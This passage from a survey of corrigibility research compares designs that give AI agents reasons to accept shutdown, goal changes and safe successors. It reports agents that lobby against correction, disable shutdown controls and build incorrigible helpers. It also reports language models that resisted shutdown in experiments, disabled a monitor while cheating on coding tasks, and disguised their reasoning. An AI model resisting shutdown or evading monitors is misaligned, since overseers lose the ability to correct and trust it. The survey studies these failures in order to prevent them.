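Hudson objects that under utility indifference, the approach behind Holtman's f_c, an agent can gain by inflating its own expectations before a shutdown, and nothing stops it from creating new agents that resist correction. Armstrong tried to solve the inflation problem with further compensatory rewards, and Holtman's proofs exclude it by assumption. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* acknowledges that stopping every possible sub-agent is still an unsolved problem.

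*Corrigibility Transformation* solves the problem of self-deception by having the designers give the reward after the agent chooses an action and before it acts. They can do this because the reward depends on the situation and the chosen action, not on the outcome. If the action would distort the agent's beliefs or replace its goal, it happens too late to affect this reward, and the agent doesn't care about later rewards.

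Hudson proved that this works even if training mistakenly produces a hedonistic agent, one that values high rewards from any goal it might have. The agent might also misunderstand the original goal, G, on which the predictions depend. Hudson expects training to select against this and suggests switching the agent between several goals to make it less likely.

### Passing corrigibility on to new agents

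A corrigible agent might build an incorrigible helper because doing so takes fewer resources, or because people can't interfere with the helper's work. Hudson calls a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and gives the agent a reason to create only agents whose goals are recursively corrigible too.

To achieve this, the designers let the agent reject updates to its helpers, to the helpers they create, and so on. An update to any helper needs the approval of every agent before that helper in the chain. The designers then subtract from the goal a penalty for creating an agent that isn't recursively corrigible, and apply the transformation to the result.

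Suppose the factory agent can add a second petrol line with either a stoppable or an unstoppable sub-agent, and the stoppable one takes one more petrol car to build. If the agent could veto every stop signal, the two lines would earn the same once built, so the agent would lose only 2 points by choosing the stoppable sub-agent. Any penalty above 2 points for the unstoppable one is enough to make the agent choose the stoppable one. The bonus for accepting updates then keeps the agent from using its veto.

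This relies on the designers knowing which actions create an incorrigible agent. Hudson says a practical version would need a definition of when one agent has created another, and that the veto over all descendants may be hard to build. Holtman's hobby club, whose members enjoy making petrol engines, would be as difficult a case here as it was for the earlier designs.

### The transformation in grid worlds

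Nobody can calculate Q_G exactly for a problem of realistic size, but a neural network can estimate it with one set of outputs and choose actions with another. The estimate may be poor, but accepting is still worth δ more than rejecting because both rewards use the same estimate.

Hudson first tested this on a small grid where an agent earns 32 points for reaching a goal. On the way it must cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile stands for a proper shutdown command and the other for an improper one. The agent can press a button to disable either tile, and it can also ignore the proper command. It should disable only the improper tile.

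Hudson trained each of five kinds of agent 64 times. With both tiles active, the trained agents did the following, in per cent of runs:

| Agent | Accepts proper shutdown | Ignores the proper command | Disables the proper tile | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 89 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Standard | 6 | 78 | 11 | 88 |
| Standard, 2 points for accepting | 6 | 78 | 11 | 86 |
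| Standard, 128 points for accepting | 9 | 75 | 11 | 86 |
| Unable to reject | 0 | 0 | 63 | 48 |

The transformed agents accepted shutdown about as often as the tile issued the command. The agents that couldn't reject the command mostly learned to disable the tile, which is the equivalent of lobbying in this grid. When nobody could send a proper command, the transformed agents reached the goal in every run.

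In the fourth row, the standard agents rarely accepted shutdown, even though accepting would have earned them 128 points, four times the reward for reaching the goal. This suggests that they had not finished learning. All the agents started from demonstrations that rejected shutdown. The transformed agents received their bonus of 8 at every step in which they were willing to accept shutdown, while the others received theirs only after they were actually shut down. Some of the transformation's advantage may therefore come from how often it gives the bonus.

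In the other grid, agents earned points for picking fruit. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update, which replaced the agent's policy with one that picks only ripe fruit. The transformed agents accepted an update in 98% of runs when fruit was plentiful and 95% when it was scarce. Agents with a large reward for accepting did so in 96% of runs when fruit was plentiful and 74% when it was scarce, and standard agents accepted in about 5%. Agents that couldn't reject updates avoided the supervised fruit. When fruit was plentiful, they picked 0.33 supervised fruit per run, compared with 7.8 for the standard agents.

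A later version of the paper includes a test with three language models, which Hudson told to cheat on 64 impossible coding tasks without getting caught by a monitor. Given the option to disable the monitor, Kimi-K2.5 did so 87.5% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 32.8% and GLM-5-Turbo 100%. Hudson then told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to actually disable it. The rates fell to 3.1%, 0% and 0%, and Kimi-K2.5, which had tried to disguise its reasoning in 47% of cases, almost completely stopped doing so. This shows that the models can follow the instruction, but it doesn't test whether training can give a model a corrigible goal, because the prompt directly forbade the unwanted action.

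### Whether training installs the intended goal

The proofs assume an agent that maximises the function its designers wrote. In the 2019 thread *New paper*, a commenter who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about trained systems that pursue goals of their own, called this kind of assumption extraordinarily strong. The commenter was at first discussing agents whose utility function concerns only abstract mathematical objects. After Holtman explained that the correction works differently, the commenter still thought the hardest part would be ensuring that a model trained with it learns to always behave accordingly.

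In the car factory example, if training never offers a chance to lobby, agents with and without the correction build the same cars at every step and deserve the same score. The training process therefore can't distinguish between them. The commenter also worried that an agent with the right goal might run its own machine learning and produce a program with a different goal.

Holtman agreed that some of the intended behaviour could be lost in training, but expected that scoring an agent on corrigible behaviour would still make it more corrigible. Holtman would prefer to train the agent first, then add the correction by modifying its software. This should be easiest for an agent that contains a recognisable search over possible actions, with a numerical score for each. Holtman didn't know how to do it for a neural network.

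The commenter saw three problems with adding the correction after training. The trained model may be too opaque to modify, it may act dangerously before training ends, and it may learn to disable the added layer. Holtman answered that training could take place in a virtual environment, and that the layer gives the agent a reason to preserve it. The second reply assumes the modification has worked, so it doesn't help with an opaque model.

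The objection is weaker against Holtman's own learning agent, which learns only how to predict the world and gets its reward function from people. It applies fully to today's leading AI systems. These are neural networks whose goals, if they have any, come from training, so their designers have no separate reward function to which they could add V_p − V_i.

The commenter preferred to make agents myopic, so they would care only about reward within the current episode. Holtman replied that a myopic agent might build successors that aren't myopic. Hudson's transformation uses an even stricter form of myopia, and its penalty on creating incorrigible agents is meant to address this worry. Every action that accepts updates also earns the bonus, even when no update arrives, which gives the training process more feedback. Hudson therefore expects networks to learn this behaviour early and keep it,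 including networks that don't really pursue a goal. However, Hudson tested the agents in the shutdown experiment on the same four layouts they had trained on, so the results don't show what the agents would do if they found a new way to block an update.

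## Comparing designs that do not rest on the agent's own value function

Holtman's correction and Hudson's transformation both put an agent's expected value into its reward, so somebody has to calculate or estimate that value. Other researchers have looked for ways to give an agent a reason to accept shutdown that doesn't depend on this value. Some of their designs give the agent a stronger reason than indifference, but most cover fewer cases. Several handle shutdown but not a change of goal, and none does much about successors.

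### An agent that is unsure of its goal

The factory agent knows exactly what a petrol car scores, so it can't learn from a button press that petrol cars are bad. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to serve a person but is unsure what that person wants. The robot can act at once and bypass the off switch, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

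Suppose the robot thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the person, and the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, because the person stops the plan if it is bad.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the other two options if the person always allows good plans and stops bad ones. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. The same reasoning shows that free information can't make a well-made decision worse on average. The agent with Holtman's correction would disable its button for a gain of 0.2 points, whereas this robot would need a gain of more than 5 points.

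That margin shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 90% sure that the plan is worth +10 rather than −10, acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 9. If the person makes the wrong choice one time in five, waiting is worth only 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 7, so the robot bypasses the switch. At even odds, it would still wait for the same person, because waiting would be worth 3 and acting 0. A robot that is certain of the plan's value defers only to a person who never makes mistakes about it.

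People would sometimes want a robot not to let its user switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is confident and wrong will also keep its operators from switching it off. Designers could make the robot less sure of itself than the evidence warrants, though it would then serve people less well.

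The robot also has less reason to wait if it can learn what people want in another way. It might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Garber and colleagues (2025), whose result Nayebi describes, found that when the robot and the person observe different things, telling the person more can also weaken the robot's incentive to wait, because the proposal to act itself conveys information.

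The robot has one permanent goal, and a press changes only its estimate of what that goal requires. Operators can therefore change its behaviour without replacing the goal, as long as it learns from them correctly. The game offers no way to repair the goal or the learning method if either is wrong. It also covers only a single decision, with no successors.

### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi's design doesn't depend on the agent trusting people's judgement, because it rewards waiting for approval directly. The agent has five separate scores:

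1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the agent tells people is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty for changing how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals.
5. **The task:** a score between −B and B.

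The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights spaced far enough apart that the task can't outweigh obedience. If B is 1 and any impact incurs a full penalty of 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough. An agent that waits scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if it lies, has a high impact and fails at its task. An agent that doesn't wait scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2.

Nayebi proved that in the one-round game, an agent following any optimal policy waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and minimizes its impact, then does the task as well as it can within those limits. The switch result needs little extra proof because waiting never affects the switch in this game.

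The theorem holds no matter how poor the person's judgement is, so the agent would also wait for the toddler. In one of Nayebi's examples, a plan is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the person approves everything. The agent asks, gets permission and causes the worse outcome. Nayebi's guarantee that people benefit on average therefore also assumes that they stop the agent whenever its plan looks worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is not itself harmful on average.

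The version with many rounds allows for errors in the learned scores and in planning. It bounds the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact. The bound is the size of the errors, times a constant that depends on the weights, times

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

where T is the number of rounds. For 25 rounds and a γ of 0.9, this sum is about 116. But the weights alone can satisfy the theorem's conditions only if γ is below one third. At 0.3, the sum is about five trillion, so the bound is useless unless the errors are almost zero. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of rewards, but the proof doesn't work out how.

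The agent's successors are safe only because the model stipulates that every sub-agent inherits the same five scores. If attackers overwrite those scores, no general test can determine whether the resulting agent will ever misbehave. Nayebi proves this using an agent that misbehaves only if an arbitrary program eventually stops running. A test that worked for every agent would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Testing an agent for a limited number of steps remains feasible.

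A later version of the paper, from February 2026, also addresses changes of goal. Nayebi adds a penalty to the low-impact score if the agent edits its own values or gets people to edit them. The formula counts differences in either direction from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. It therefore also penalises the agent for blocking an edit that would otherwise have happened, whether the edit came from its operators or from an attacker.

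### Preferences that ignore how long the agent runs

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proved three theorems about why useful agents tend to interfere with their shutdown buttons. The first shows that an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome in which nobody presses it, and will try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. The second suggests that any agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The third shows that a more patient agent, one that cares more about the future, will give up more now to influence a later press.

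In the endless factory, the uncorrected agent's patience determines how far ahead a gain can be and still make lobbying worthwhile. One act of lobbying loses the agent 2 points now, and delaying the press by a step gains it 10 points later. With γ at 0.5, lobbying is worthwhile only if the gain is at most two steps away. With γ at 0.9 the limit is 15 steps, and at 0.99 it is 160. Making the agent impatient would protect the button but would also make the agent bad at long projects.

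Thornley uses the theorems to guide design, since an agent is sure to leave the button alone only if it violates at least one of their assumptions. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) drops the assumption that preferences are complete. If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between two options, the slightest improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. Thornley's agent instead has preferences only between courses of events with the same number of steps before shutdown.

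Now suppose that pressing the factory's button closes the factory for good. The agent would prefer making 60 cars in six steps to making 59 in six steps. But it would have no preference between any six-step run and any seven-step run, however many cars each produced. In Thornley's behavioural sense, this means it would choose between them at random. No assignment of a single utility number to each run can describe these preferences. If a six-step run had the same utility as a seven-step run with 70 cars and also as one with 69, the two seven-step runs would have to have equal utility, even though the agent prefers the one with 70.

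Actions in the real world usually leave some chance of every length. With some further conditions, Thornley shows that the agent then maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. For example, suppose that lobbying uses up one car and raises the chance of a seventh step from 10% to 90%:

| Action | Cars in a six-step run | Cars in a seven-step run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
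| No lobbying | 60 | 70 | 61 |
| Lobbying | 59 | 69 | 68 |

An ordinary agent lobbies because it compares the averages. Thornley's agent doesn't, because lobbying would lose it a car whether it runs for the shorter or the longer time. This works even if its other preferences are bad, and designers don't have to calculate a compensating reward. But a side benefit could still lead the agent to disable the button. If disabling it produced one extra car, for example, the agent would make 61 or 71 cars instead of 60 or 70.

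The designers train such an agent by giving it less reward when it repeatedly chooses runs of the same length, and by keeping it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. Its best policy is then to choose the length at random.

An agent with incomplete preferences might make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. For example, it could swap a six-step run with 60 cars for a seven-step run, then swap that for a six-step run with 59 cars. A capable agent might complete its preferences to avoid such losses. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, for instance by refusing any trade that would leave it with a worse version of something it gave up. Some philosophers consider this irrational because the agent's choices then depend on the past, but a designer only needs it to be possible.

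Thornley's proposal addresses shutdown but not modification or successors. In Holtman's original factory, the button changes the goal and the run always lasts 25 steps. Thornley's agent has ordinary preferences between runs of 25 steps, so it would lobby like the uncorrected agent. To change its goal, people would have to shut it down and start a new agent.

### Counting the next goal's score

A draft essay by the philosopher Goldstein addresses changes to an agent's goals. It adapts the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's theory of how people should make choices that will change what they want. The agent judges each action by a weighted average of its present utility function and the one it will have afterwards, so it falls between the realistic agent and the hedonistic one.

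In Goldstein's example, an agent has made 500 paperclips, each worth 1 point. If it keeps its goal, it will make 500 more, for a total of 1,000 points. If it accepts a new goal, it will make 500 staples, each worth 10 points by that goal. This outcome is worth 500 points under the agent's present utility function and 5,000 under its future one. With equal weights, the average is 2,750, which is more than 1,000, so the agent accepts the new goal.

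This depends on how many points the new goal gives per staple. At 3 points a staple, the average is only 1,000, so the agent would resist any lower score. The agent must also trust people to install the goal they promised.

The main risk is reward hacking, in which the agent raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. This agent does best if it keeps making paperclips under a function that scores each one at 10, an outcome that averages 5,500. It therefore has a reason to rewrite its own function or manipulate people into changing it for the agent.

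Goldstein suggests giving less weight to more generous functions. In the staple example, the agent is indifferent at a weight of one ninth. It resists the change at lower weights and seeks it at higher ones, as the factory agent lobbied for or against the change when its compensation was wrong. Goldstein considers borrowing the precise weighting of utility indifference. But the right weight depends on what the agent expects to achieve under each goal, so this would bring back the calculation that the other designs avoid.

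### Making shutdown the goal

An agent that wants to be shut down won't resist shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an early model by Martin and colleagues in which the reward is zero in the shutdown state and negative in every other state. If each step scores −1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, running forever is worth −10 and stopping is worth 0. The agent therefore shuts down as soon as it can and does no useful work.

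Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, gives an agent the primary goal of shutting down and the secondary goal of helping people, and tries to make it useful by putting its shutdown button out of reach. The agent runs inside two nested software enclosures, with the button between them. The outer one is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that an agent with any dangerous ability could get out and press the button. For instance, the designers might set up a public web page that opens the inner enclosure as soon as anyone visits it. An agent that gained unrestricted access to the internet, or could talk a person into visiting the page, could then shut itself down at once.

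This design intentionally violates the third condition of Soares and colleagues, which forbids giving the agent an incentive to get its shutdown button pressed. It might work better than the other designs when people can't tell how dangerous an agent has become, because nobody has to notice the danger and decide to act.

The main risk is in how the agent brings about its shutdown. It might do something drastic, or delay while it changes the world to make sure its plan succeeds. It might first create other powerful AI systems to ensure it stays off, which would also be a failure on successors. Conitzer would tell the agent to shut down quickly and without side effects, but this is difficult to specify precisely. People could also defeat the purpose by strengthening the inner enclosure every time the agent escapes, or they could come to depend on the agent for years before it finds a way out.

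Conitzer doesn't expect a general proof that adding this goal is at least harmless, partly because an agent that escaped all control might happen to be good for people. The design offers no direct way to change the agent's goals, but people could modify the agent after it shuts down.

### Is shutdown as hard as the theorems suggest?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), Thorstad questions whether researchers have shown that the problem is hard in the cases that matter most. Thorstad considers only whether capable agents would obey a request to shut down when their actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and disputes four arguments that they would not.

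Omohundro's argument, the oldest of the four, is that most goals give an agent a reason to preserve itself. Thorstad points out that an agent may have many goals at once, and that a catastrophe would set back many of them. Self-preservation helps with some goals, but this doesn't show that it outweighs the agent's goals taken together.

Another argument relies on experiments in which language models resisted shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Giving shutdown priority over every other instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading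 models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance may have come from unclear instructions, and notes that nothing harmful depended on the outcome.

Thorstad objects that the agent in Thornley's first theorem has not been asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might want to keep running until people ask it to stop, then stop because it takes the request as evidence of danger or simply wants to respect it.

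This is a good reply for an agent like the robot in the off-switch game, which already cares what people want. It doesn't work for the factory agent, whose utility depends only on cars. That agent could fully understand why people object to petrol cars and still lobby. Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that real agents will be this indifferent to people. That is a fair point about the burden of proof, but a designer still has to plan for agents that turn out to be indifferent.

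The fourth argument, from Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), concerns an agent in a situation unlike any in its training. For any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice there, they swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to. After the swap, the agent can collect that state's reward repeatedly, so with little discounting, shutdown becomes a worse choice. If there are nine such states and training leaves all these reward functions equally likely, the agent chooses shutdown at most one time in ten.

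Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. Similarly, it could apply what it has learned about shutdown requests to new situations. This objection is strong because today's models do generalise this way, though imperfectly.

Thorstad also argues that some proposed solutions make agents less useful. For example, in *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents by Thornley's method. In small grid worlds, the agents learned to choose the length of a run almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for that length. If a two-step run can be extended to five steps, an ordinary agent extends it to collect more coins, but a fully neutral agent does so only half the time, however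 many coins the longer run offers.

The loss would look different in a car factory, where no action guarantees that the agent will run for a particular length of time. Thornley's agent would give up nothing to keep itself running, so it wouldn't sacrifice even one car to fireproof its own computer. People could do the fireproofing themselves or reward the agent directly for doing it. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely an ordinary agent is to resist shutdown, which Thorstad considers unsettled.

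Thorstad's narrow definition also leaves out most of what the factory example is about. An agent could obey every shutdown request in an emergency and still lobby against a new goal, leave a broken button unrepaired or build helpers that nobody can stop.

### Which design suits which problem

When operators know more than the agent does, uncertainty about the goal gives it the best reason to defer. When operators are often wrong but must keep control, Nayebi's ranking is more reliable. Thornley's preferences suit an agent that people will replace and never retrain. The correction function still has the more complete theory for repeated changes of goal.

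| Design | Why the agent accepts shutdown | Changes of goal | Successors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction function (Holtman) | a payment cancels its loss | covered by the same payment | needs an extra safety term | tiny side benefits can decide whether it disables the button |
| Uncertain goal (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | a press is evidence that its plan is bad | it updates its estimate, but its basic goal is fixed | not in the model | a confident robot overrules people who make mistakes |
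| Ranked scores (Nayebi) | waiting for approval outranks the task | penalty for causing or blocking an edit | inherit the scores by stipulation | obeys bad decisions; weak guarantee over many rounds |
| Same-length preferences (Thornley) | the length of a run doesn't count | no protection | outside the proposal | won't protect itself even when that would be useful |
| Averaged utilities (Goldstein) | only if the shutdown goal scores highly enough | accepts generous new goals | not in the formula | manipulates people to get an easier goal |
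| Shutdown as the goal (Conitzer) | it wants to shut down | possible after shutdown | may create them to make sure it stays off | may shut down in a harmful way |
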